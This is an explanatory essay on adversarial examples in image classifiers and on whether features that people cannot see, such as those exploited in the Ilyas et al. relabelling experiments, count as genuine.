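# Should human vision decide which features count as genuine in image classifiers?

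## What a feature is, and three meanings of "genuine"

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A computer adjusts their settings using example pictures, so no programmer has to write down what a cat looks like. They label ordinary photographs very well, but a change too slight for people to notice can make them give a different answer, often with high confidence. Researchers at first thought this was a defect that arose because networks memorised coincidences in their examples. Later experiments suggested that some of the unnoticed patterns do predict the right label on new pictures. This started a dispute over whether such patterns are genuine features even though people do not see them, or whether human vision should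 set the standard.

### Training, testing and features

To build a classifier, researchers take a collection of pictures, each labeled with its class, and split it into a training set and a test set. The network learns from the training set, and the researchers then score it on the test set, which they kept out of training. Much of the work on this subject uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and 10,000 test pictures.

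During training, the network gives every class a score, and a formula called the loss turns those scores into one number that grows as the answer departs from the label. The computer then calculates the gradient, which shows in which direction and how steeply the loss would change if each setting in the network moved slightly. It adjusts each setting in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next pictures. The finished network's clean accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. High clean accuracy is evidence that the network has learned something that holds beyond its training pictures.

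No one tells the network which patterns to use. In everyday speech, a cat's features are its ears or its tail, but machine learning uses the word much more broadly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. That includes a measure of how furry the picture looks, and also a weighted sum of the brightness of four hundred scattered pixels, which we have no word for. In the paper's simplest model, which has two classes, the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks a class according to whether the total is positive or negative. In a deep network, the features are the numbers in the last layer before the output, and training shapes both the features and their weights.

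Ordinary training weights a feature only by its usefulness, meaning its correlation with the correct label across the data. As Ilyas and colleagues remark, a tail is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

### A panda becomes a gibbon

The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda and moved its colour values up or down by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The result looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The philosopher Buckner (2020) repeats this figure in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. When the network was given the pattern of shifts alone, it labelled it a nematode with low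 confidence, so the pattern was not a faint image of a gibbon laid over the panda.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a set limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Finding one uses the gradient of the loss, as training does, but to increase the loss instead of reducing it. Training adjusts the network, but an attacker leaves it fixed and works out, for each colour value in the picture, whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss. The attacker then changes every value at once by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. The attacker did not choose "gibbon" here, because the calculation only makes "panda" less likely. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives a version that lowers the loss for a chosen wrong answer instead, and adds that the method was designed to be fast, not to find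 the smallest change that works.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a sum to show how changes too small to see can alter a network's output. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of 3,000 colour values by a weight whose average size is 0.1, and adds the results. If each value shifts by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by 0.03 × 0.1 × 3,000, which is 9. With twice as many values, each shifted by the same amount, it moves by 18. Random noise of the same size barely moves the total, because its positive and negative effects cancel on average. The argument does not settle whether the weights depend on accidents of the training set or on something that recurs in new pictures.

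### Perturbation budgets and adversarial training

An attack counts as a fair test only if it leaves the picture recognisable, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps, about 3 percent of the range. The attack on the panda picture used a budget of roughly one step.

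Within that limit, a single jump along the gradient often misses the most damaging change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore search in stages. Their program starts from a random point within the limit, computes the gradient, moves each value by 2 steps, brings any value that is more than 8 steps from its original back to 8, and repeats. "Worst perturbation" therefore means the worst that the search finds. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of a few pictures, and the final losses were similar, which suggests that other gradient-based searches would not do much better. A much worse perturbation that no gradient leads to could still exist.

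Adversarial training uses the same search to attack each training picture, then adjusts the network to label the attacked version correctly. This is repeated throughout training, with each attack aimed at the current network. It discourages the network from using non-robust features, which are useful but can have their link with the label destroyed or reversed by an allowed change. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures somewhat. In 2017 the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy on pictures attacked within the 8/255 budget, was 45.8%.

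*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised these figures to 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust, using 500 million training samples, most of them synthetic. That is real progress on ten classes of very small pictures. But vision-language models, which match pictures with text, are still highly vulnerable to small perturbations, according to *T-VSS* (2026).

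### Where human judgement comes in

People supply most of the labels, and *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) assumes that they label images by features they can recognise. It doesn't necessarily follow that a program should identify cats by the features people see in them. A person may label a picture as a cat because of its ears and tail, while another pattern in the same pictures, which the person never noticed, matches the label just as reliably.

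It is hard to measure directly how much label information such patterns carry. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) separated CIFAR-10 pictures into coarse structure and fine detail, which is almost invisible to people at some settings. They trained networks on one part alone and tested them on whole pictures. Networks trained on coarse structure reached between 62% and 77% accuracy, depending on where the cut was made. Those trained on fine detail reached between 9% and 20%, where guessing gives 10%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that coarse structure generalises better because people organised and annotated the data. The test is harsh on fine detail, though, because whole pictures are very different from the data those networks were trained on. For some pictures, a network trained in the ordinary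 way labelled the fine detail correctly and the coarse version incorrectly, although the coarse version looked nearly identical to the original.

Human judgement also shapes the budget, the limit on how much an attack may change a picture. Researchers give the attacked picture the original's label, assuming that a person would still give the same answer. Mądry and colleagues say the allowed changes should capture "perceptual similarity between images". The test for whether a feature is non-robust therefore already relies on a rough approximation of human vision.

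A change within 8/255 is not necessarily invisible to people. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong and had three people and the language model GPT-4 label them. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label, and in 39% of those cases most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. All three people belonged to the research team, and the attacks targeted a network that had been hardened against them, so the count is an estimate for one unusual case.

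### Three things "genuine" can mean

Much of the disagreement arises because "genuine" has several meanings. A genuine feature may be one that predicts the label on new data. A test set can settle whether a feature does this, and it rules out patterns that happened to go with "cat" only in the training pictures. Ilyas and colleagues use this meaning when they call non-robust features valuable and deny that these features are artefacts of a limited sample.

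"Genuine" may also mean that the feature belongs to the object pictured, and not to the camera, the dataset or the model. A test set is much less help in checking this, because its pictures usually come from the same sources as the training pictures. Buckner uses "artefact" for the failure he is worried about, a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument or a processing method interacts with the world. His simplest example is lens flare. The flare in a photograph carries good information about where the light was, but it is as much a product of the lens as of the light. Ilyas and colleagues use the same word for a pattern that fails on new data. An artefact in Buckner's sense may predict very well, so showing that a pattern holds on new data does not rule out that it is one.

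"Genuine" may also mean that a person would use the feature. Buckner asks whether people would sort things by these features if they could recognise them. The condition matters because someone may ignore a pattern either because they can't see it or because it seems irrelevant.

These meanings can pick out different features. People recognise a ship partly by the sea around it, although the sea is not part of the ship. Some birds have colour contrasts in their plumage that people can't see, because seeing them requires an extra type of colour receptor, but those contrasts are still part of the bird.

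The trace a camera leaves in its pictures is a clearer example of a predictive feature that no one would use. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers other programs can use. A simple classifier given only those numbers could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression a picture had undergone, with more than 80% accuracy for some encoders, though people often can't see such differences. It could also identify which of nine manufacturers had made the camera, with accuracy well above chance, even after the researchers masked 95% of the picture to hide what it showed.

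Suppose someone collects dog photographs mostly from phones and cat photographs mostly from older digital cameras. The phone's trace will predict "dog" on new pictures gathered the same way, so it passes the test of prediction. But it has nothing to do with dogs, and a person deciding whether a picture shows a dog would not use it. It is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but fails on data from elsewhere. Ramos and colleagues created this effect artificially by using image processing to pair traces with object classes. The traces improved object recognition when they matched the object's class and harmed it when they matched another class. Ramos and colleagues say only that such pairings may occur in real collections.

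The labels for the camera task came from data that cameras write into their image files, not from people looking at the images. The trace that misleads the dog classifier is the right thing for a program to use when its task is to identify cameras.

One view is that human vision should decide which features are genuine. On this view, a program has not learned what a panda is if a change no viewer can detect alters its classification. Goodfellow and colleagues took a similar view in 2014, when they concluded that such classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels.

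Ilyas and colleagues count a pattern as a real feature of the data if it reliably predicts the label on new pictures, whether or not people can see it. In their view, adversarial examples surprise people because people have their own way of measuring how similar two pictures are, and the patterns in the data need not match it.

Buckner thinks the standard depends on the purpose, since a pattern that is a nuisance in one investigation may be the subject of another. Until researchers can tell which useful patterns are artefacts of the networks, he would neither discard the ones people cannot see nor trust them uncritically.

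## Experiments that train classifiers on patterns people cannot see

The claim that patterns people cannot see can predict labels on new pictures rests largely on experiments that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They built training sets in which the pictures' visible content was useless or misleading, trained networks on them, and tested whether the networks could classify ordinary pictures. The design depends on an exact definition of a non-robust feature.

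### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature f turns a picture x into a number. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1, because otherwise anyone could make a feature look more useful by multiplying it by ten. For a positive number ρ, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

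where E stands for the average over all pictures and their labels. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the sign of the feature matches the label, so a high average means that the feature usually points to the right class.

Now suppose an attacker may add any change δ from a set of allowed changes, Δ(x). A feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where inf is the lowest value that any δ in Δ(x) can produce. The attacker chooses the worst change for each picture separately. A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

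Suppose a feature's y · f(x) averages 0.6 on unaltered pictures. If an attacker can lower it by 0.2 on every picture, the average is still 0.4 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.9, the average drops to −0.3 and the feature tends to point to the wrong class. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on how much the attacker may alter the pictures as well as on the feature itself. Ilyas and colleagues work this out mathematically for two idealised classes with bell-shaped distributions.

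### Cats labelled as deer

Ilyas and colleagues could not simply delete the ears and tail from a photograph and leave everything else, so they kept the visible content and changed the labels. They first trained a ResNet-50, a common fifty-layer network design, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. Then they chose a target class for each training picture.

Suppose the picture shows a cat and the target is "deer". A program used the network's gradient to alter the picture in 100 steps so that the network would classify it as a deer, keeping the total change within 0.5. Unlike the 8/255 limit, this total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture would move each by about 2.3 steps out of 255. A person still sees a cat, but the picture went into the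 new training set labelled "deer".

Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels. They made two versions of the training set. In the random-target version, each picture's target class was chosen at random. In the fixed-target version, the target was always the next class in the list, so all cats were labelled "deer", all deer were labelled "dog", and so on. They repeated the experiment on restricted ImageNet, a selection of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, using a budget of 3.

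| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, compared with about 10% for guessing.

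The fixed-target score is lower, but it is the better evidence, because the random-target score may come partly from robust features. With random targets, a picture labelled "deer" may show a cat, a ship or anything else, so its visible content has no link with the label before the attack. But the attack could create a weak one. Pushing a picture towards "deer" may make it very slightly browner, and if brown is a visible mark of deer, a network could learn this robust feature from thousands of faint hints.

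With fixed targets, every picture labelled "deer" shows a cat. A network that learned from the visible content would learn to call cats deer, since a faint brown tint can't outweigh a whole visible cat, and it would get ordinary test pictures wrong. Yet the network labelled 43.7% of the test pictures correctly. It gave only 16.2% of them the next class in the list, which is the label that the visible content of its training set would suggest.

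Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control in which an adversarially trained network guided the changes. Such a network makes little use of non-robust features, so small changes aimed at fooling it should carry few of them. A new network trained on that fixed-target set labelled 5.8% of the test pictures correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class. Wrong labels alone therefore don't produce the effect; the changes must also exploit an ordinary network.

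### Filtering the pictures through a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to do the reverse, keeping the robust features and removing the rest. No one has a list of robust features, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For a picture of a ship, this network's features form a list of numbers. A program started from some other training picture, picked at random, and altered it over 1,000 steps until the network produced nearly the same list of numbers for it as for the ship. In symbols, it minimised

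‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

where x is the ship, x′ is the picture under alteration, and g turns a picture into the network's list of numbers. The program could change the picture as much as it needed to. The result went into a "robustified" training set with the label "ship". Anything that the network ignores should still come from the random starting picture, and so should have no link with the label.

As a control, they built another set the same way, but with an ordinary network as the filter. They then trained new networks on both sets without adversarial training. The budgets in this table use the same measure as the 0.5 limit above.

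| Training, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered pictures | Attacked, budget 0.25 | Attacked, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robustified pictures withstood about half of the weaker attacks, although its training included no attacked pictures. Changing only the pictures reduced the vulnerability, so the vulnerability doesn't come from the training method alone. The network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Under the weaker attack, it scored 77.33% on the robustified pictures it had trained on, 62.49% on new robustified pictures and 48.27% on ordinary test pictures. Ilyas and colleagues therefore attribute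 the gap partly to imperfect generalisation and partly to the difference between robustified and ordinary pictures.

Non-robust features could also explain transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. If the data contain a useful pattern, two networks may both learn it, and a change that exploits it will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target pictures they had made with the ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from those pictures were also, when trained normally, fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. But five designs are a small sample, and a design might both learn more from the pictures and be fooled more often simply because it closely resembles the ResNet-50.

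### The objections of 2019

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical commenters independently rebuilt the relabelling experiment and found that it worked; the disagreement was over how to interpret the result.

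Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to each comment in *Discussion and Author Responses* and repeated the reasoning behind their experiment. They argued that at least some adversarial examples must involve patterns that help to classify ordinary pictures, because a second network trained on those examples succeeded on the test set. If the examples only exploited patterns that networks respond to by mistake and that have no bearing on new pictures, the second network would have learned the same irrelevant patterns and failed.

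Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the second network was learning from the first one, and that the small changes to the pictures were unnecessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of the test pictures right, and had it label all 50,000 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it got wrong, unaltered and with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% on the test set. In another version, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels recognised 91% of handwritten digits. Wallace called this a form of distillation, which means training one network on the answers of another.

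Engstrom and colleagues answered that the second network can have a different design from the first, so it can't be copying the first network's settings. It can still copy the features, which is what they had claimed. If a half-trained network mistakes a horse for a frog because the background is green, the next network still learns from the wrong label that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

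I think... the answer turns on what the copied features are.

That reply explains why the second network succeeds, since it could not do well on new pictures without responding to something in them that correlates with the label. But people can see a green background, and Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels does not by itself prove there is a pattern people can't see.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether visible hints had slipped into the relabelled pictures. He took ten features from a very simple robust classifier, each a weighted sum of colour values that he could prove robust, and trained a classifier that could use only these ten. It labelled 23.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly when trained on the random-target set, well above guessing, and 6.81% when trained on the fixed-target set, which is below guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total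 of 88%, but that appears to be the figure for restricted ImageNet. The matching total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the hints may account for a larger share than his comparison suggests. Tests with more complex robust features might also find more hints. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and said that concern about such hints was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target set.

In another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh asked what such features might look like. For a feature that is a weighted sum of colour values, he split the usefulness that survives an attack into two terms:

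E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖Σ

The first term is the ordinary usefulness. In the second, ε is the budget and a is the list of weights. ‖a‖\* is the most that a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum, and ‖a‖Σ is how much the sum normally varies between pictures. A feature is therefore fragile when an attacker can change it a lot but it varies very little between ordinary pictures.

Goh broke CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs down into simple patterns, from coarse to fine. The finer patterns were less robust and less useful, and no single pattern was both useful and non-robust. But the sum of many weak, non-robust patterns was both. He also found a less interesting way to meet the definition of a useful non-robust feature, by mixing a robust, useful pattern with a non-robust one unrelated to the label. An attacker can disrupt the mixture through its non-robust part, although all its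 usefulness comes from the robust part.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows such mixtures, but argued that the fixed-target experiment rules them out as the explanation. An attack on a cat picture would flip only the useless part of the mixture. The robust part would still indicate a cat, but the picture would now be labeled "deer", so a network that learned from it would fail on the test set. They left a better definition to future work.

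Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful feature. He trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for image changes that would fool one target network while the other ten still gave the right answer. The search minimized the sum of the target network's loss for a chosen wrong class and the other networks' average loss for the true class. With a budget of 8/255, these changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. The usual attack fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time.

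Nakkiran then ran the fixed-target experiment with his own adversarial examples. The new network labelled only 2.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly and assigned 75.9% to the class after the correct one in the list, so it had learned from the visible content. This also counts against Wallace's explanation. The labels in this set agree with the first network's answers as well as those in the original experiment do, yet the new network did not recover the first network's ability to classify.

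He also built a dataset with no fragile pattern to exploit. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple rule could tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker changed every colour value by 0.9. A change of 0.01 made a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels misclassify almost every test picture, while a network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

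Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to trace only some adversarial examples to useful features, so repairing a network's other flaws won't eliminate adversarial examples. They added that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer between networks, and that training on them doesn't help a classifier recognize ordinary images, as one would expect if transfer depends on useful features.

Engstrom and colleagues point out that their fixed-target network followed the unseen patterns more often than the visible ones, by 43.7% to 16.2%. Nakkiran's figures for the usual attack weaken this part of their case. In that version, with the 8/255 budget, the network followed the visible content more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Networks can learn the unseen patterns in both cases, but whether they follow them more often than the visible ones depends on the details of the attack and the training.

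### How many attacks exploit the data

Nakkiran showed that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but not how common each is. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this in 2026. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. They measured how far an adversarial change moved that average and divided that by the usual distance between unaltered pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks also respond as if the picture now belonged to another class, while a score near 0 means the change exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network.

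The answer depended strongly on the budget, which is how far each colour value could move. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 at a budget of one step, 39.6% at three steps, 14.5% at five and 0.2% at eight. So at eight steps, the most common budget, almost every successful attack changed something that the network's sister networks also responded to.

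Blind spots were also less stable. Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops and colour shifts to the attacked pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while about 86% of those built by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct one. Training that steers networks away from settings where the loss rises steeply nearby removed many of the blind spots but did not increase the size of the change needed to alter the shared patterns.

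The score depends on the assumption that anything separately trained networks share comes from the data. Networks of the same design could also share a quirk of that design, which the score would count as a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for designs whose results vary a lot between training runs.

They also looked again at the robustified pictures and found a much larger gap than the 2019 table suggests. Under attacks of size 8/255, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while a network with ordinary training on robustified pictures kept 2.0%. At 3/255, the figures were 83.2% and 42.2%. These attacks aimed at one chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so neither network would do better against an untargeted attack.

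*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) suggested that robust features alone might not make a network reliably robust. Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation. If the network trained on robustified pictures were failing because of blind spots, most successful attacks on it should have scored near 0, but at 8/255 only 9.6% scored below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues also used this network as a filter to make a second robustified set. The new pictures looked like their random starting pictures, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network.

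They conclude that the non-robust features had returned. A robust feature may be built from many fragile ones, and a new network trained on the robustified pictures can pick out the fragile parts. If so, the 2019 procedure never fully removed the non-robust features. The procedure still helped at 3/255, where an ordinary network kept only 3.7%.

### Whether the unseen patterns are useful elsewhere

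All of these experiments use networks that learn from labels. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without them. They considered contrastive learning (in which a network learns to match altered versions of the same picture), masked image modelling (in which it fills in hidden parts of a picture) and diffusion models (which learn to remove noise). Non-robust features helped little in these settings, while robust features and those of ordinary pictures transferred well. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they help under one way of training but not under others.

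This counts against treating non-robust features as equal to robust ones in every respect. It doesn't contradict the relabelling result, because a pattern can predict a label very well and be nearly useless for filling in a missing patch. The word "real" in their title sets a higher standard than prediction on new pictures, because a feature must also be useful for several purposes.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) question what the altered pictures contain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They start from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units by letting features share units, which is called superposition. This works because most pictures activate only a few features, so the features rarely interfere with each other. But an attacker can activate many at once. If each feature i overlaps with a target feature by a small amount εᵢ, and the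 attacker raises it by δᵢ, the target changes by the sum of the products δᵢεᵢ. The sum can be large even when each product is negligible, much as in the sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain the panda.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed more of them together and became easier to attack, except for a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing. Among the networks they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary one as in the robust one.

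No one can yet control superposition in a real network or measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which are designed to break a network's activity down into separate features, on versions of a ResNet-18 with different degrees of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions more accurately, as one would expect if those versions pack their features less densely. The evidence for real networks is indirect and covers only the effect of robustness on superposition.

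They also explain the relabelling result by proposing that the attack encodes overlapping combinations of features that are themselves useful. If so, a new network could learn to classify from the altered pictures even when no single unseen pattern in ordinary photographs matched the change. However, their main experiments test the link between superposition and vulnerability, not this explanation.

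### Prediction and the object in the picture

A network trained on the altered pictures can classify ordinary ones, so it must have learned something that predicts labels on new data, however that learning happens. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that other researchers collected later. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%, so the result doesn't depend on one much-used test set.

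The experiment can't show that the pattern belongs to the cat or the deer. Suppose someone ran it on the collection of dog photographs from phones and cat photographs from older cameras. An attack that pushes a cat picture towards "dog" could add a faint imitation of the phone's trace, if it fits within the budget. A second network trained on the relabelled pictures would then learn to associate the trace with "dog", and it would do well on test pictures from the same collection.

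Each step would work as it did on CIFAR-10. Transfer wouldn't expose the mistake either, since other networks trained on the same collection could learn the same trace. The pattern may also be an artefact of the networks, as Buckner fears. Researchers could check for the camera's trace, at least, by photographing both kinds of animal with both kinds of camera. The trace would then no longer predict the label, while a pattern in the animals' fur still would.

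## Arguments for and against a human standard

The relabelling experiment showed that networks can learn to classify ordinary photographs from patterns that people don't notice. Whether people should still decide which patterns count depends on what a label means, what counts as evidence for it, and why anyone should trust their own sense of which things are alike, so a higher test score would not settle the question.

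### Why a tail has no special status for a classifier

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon". Their argument has four premises:

1. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for predicting the label.
2. Some patterns that people can't see predict the label well.
3. A network trained in the ordinary way will therefore use those patterns along with the visible ones.
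4. A pattern counts as non-robust only relative to a limit on small changes, and people choose that limit to suit their own sense of which pictures look alike.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that adversarial vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the data and a human idea of similarity. On this view, a network that relies on a pattern people cannot see has made no mistake about its data.

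They make the mismatch exact in a model with two classes, whose measurements follow bell curves around the averages μ and −μ. If the measurements vary independently, the best classifier gives measurement i the weight

wᵢ = μᵢ / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is its standard deviation, the typical spread within a class. A positive weighted total means one class and a negative total the other.

Suppose one measurement averages 1 in cats and −1 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Another averages 0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On its own, the second sorts about 98% of the animals correctly and the first sorts 84%, because accuracy depends on how large the gap between the classes is relative to the spread. The formula gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 40, so an average cat scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. An attacker who lowers the second measurement by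 0.2 reduces the score to −3, and the classifier labels the cat a dog. Lowering the first measurement by 0.2 would reduce the score only to 4.8.

A change of 0.2 is small in the raw units that limit the attacker, but it is four standard deviations of the second measurement, enough to turn an average cat into an average dog on that measurement. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the vulnerability in their model comes from the disagreement between these two ways of measuring distance, and that adversarial training blends the two. The classifier then behaves as if the second measurement varied more than it does, and gives it less weight. This lowers accuracy, and dropping the second measurement altogether would reduce it from about 99% to 84% in the invented example.

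The argument works against the claim that the network has misread its training data, but it doesn't show that the human preference for visible features is arbitrary. A new camera or a different compression setting might also shift the second measurement by 0.2, and the classifier would then fail just as it does under attack. A tail is not special to a classifier because the training procedure takes account of only the label. A person may have a better reason to prefer the tail, such as knowing that a cat still has one when the camera changes.

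### Colours that birds can see

Buckner makes a simpler argument from bird plumage. Many birds are tetrachromats, with four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, so they can see plumage contrasts that people can't. A patch that looks drab to a person may help to explain why a mating display works. So people's inability to see a pattern is not enough reason to dismiss it, because the pattern can still be part of the object.

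This argument seems right, but it shows only a possibility. We have evidence for the plumage contrast besides the bird's response. An instrument can measure the light that the feathers reflect, and a biologist can alter the patch and see whether other birds behave differently. The main evidence for the patterns in the relabelled pictures is that networks succeed when they use them.

Buckner also admits that the example makes the distinction he needs less clear. Philosophers since John Locke have often held that shape and number belong to objects, while colour depends partly on the observer. If the extra colours the bird sees are real features of the plumage even though they depend on its receptors, then a network's pattern can't be unreal merely because it depends on the network. But some observer-dependent patterns plainly do mislead, so we need another way to identify them.

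### Holding machines to a standard that people don't meet

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, Buckner (2021) accuses many critics of neural networks of "anthropofabulation", his term for taking human performance as the measure of intelligence while exaggerating how good it is. He borrows the diagnosis from animal psychology. In some comparisons, human subjects sat in a familiar caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas, and sceptics overlooked how much this difference might matter.

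Buckner argues that critics judge networks unfairly on adversarial examples. They fault a network for confidently naming an object in a picture that looks meaningless to people. But the network had to choose a label from its list, while a person could have said that the picture showed nothing in particular. The two answers may differ because of the rules of the test. Buckner also argues that a network should not be faulted for detecting patterns that people miss, just as Einstein was not faulted for seeing things in the equations for gravity that others had not.

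He also calls "genuine" and "real" "baldly honorific" when critics apply them to mental abilities, because the critics can change the criteria whenever a machine meets the old ones. His example is a claim that networks don't do "real" learning because a real learner could demonstrate what it had learned from formal definitions, a standard by which children don't really learn to walk. The same criticism applies to "genuine feature" unless the speaker says which test a feature has to pass.

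The charge of bias undermines the argument that a network isn't intelligent because it makes errors people don't. It doesn't settle whether a particular pattern comes from the cat or from the camera. Removing an unfair comparison also doesn't show that networks and people see alike, and Buckner says he isn't trying to establish that.

*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses a 2023 article in which the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that the evidence for human-like object recognition in networks is remarkably weak. They want researchers to test the claim that networks recognize objects as humans do severely, with experiments that it would probably fail if it were false. If they are right, scientists should be wary of using networks as models of human vision. But their criticism gives little support to a human standard for features, because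 a pattern can predict the label well whether or not people use it.

### People define the classes

The most natural argument for a human standard starts from the labels:

1. People define the classes and supply the labels.
2. An attack changes a pattern in the picture while people go on giving the same label.
3. Nothing that can change while the label stays the same is part of what the label means.

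This suggests that the pattern is not part of what "cat" means, and that a classifier relying on it has learned the wrong thing.

The first half of that conclusion is fair, but the second half confuses what defines a label with what is evidence for it. Rain is water falling from clouds. Wet pavement is good evidence of rain on most days, although a hose can wet the pavement on a dry one. Similarly, people's use of the word "cat" settles which animals are cats, but a pattern that nobody notices may still be evidence that a picture shows one. An adversarial attack, like the hose, produces the evidence without the thing it normally indicates.

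The argument would also rule out features that everyone accepts. If someone edits the tail out of a photograph of a cat, people still say "cat". By the same reasoning, a tail is not part of what "cat" means, and a classifier should not use it.

The worry about fragile patterns is still partly justified, because a pattern that usually predicts the right label becomes poor evidence if people often tamper with it. Whether a fragile pattern is reliable enough depends on who might alter the pictures and how much harm a mistake would do. The risk is acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for a security camera.

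The premise that people supply the labels should also distinguish deciding what a word covers from judging each picture. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, note that image collections record what people perceive and not "some verified ground truth". Human perception is a proxy for an oracle, an imagined source of correct answers, and a proxy can be wrong. If a hurried labeller takes a fox for a dog, the label is wrong by the ordinary human meaning of "dog".

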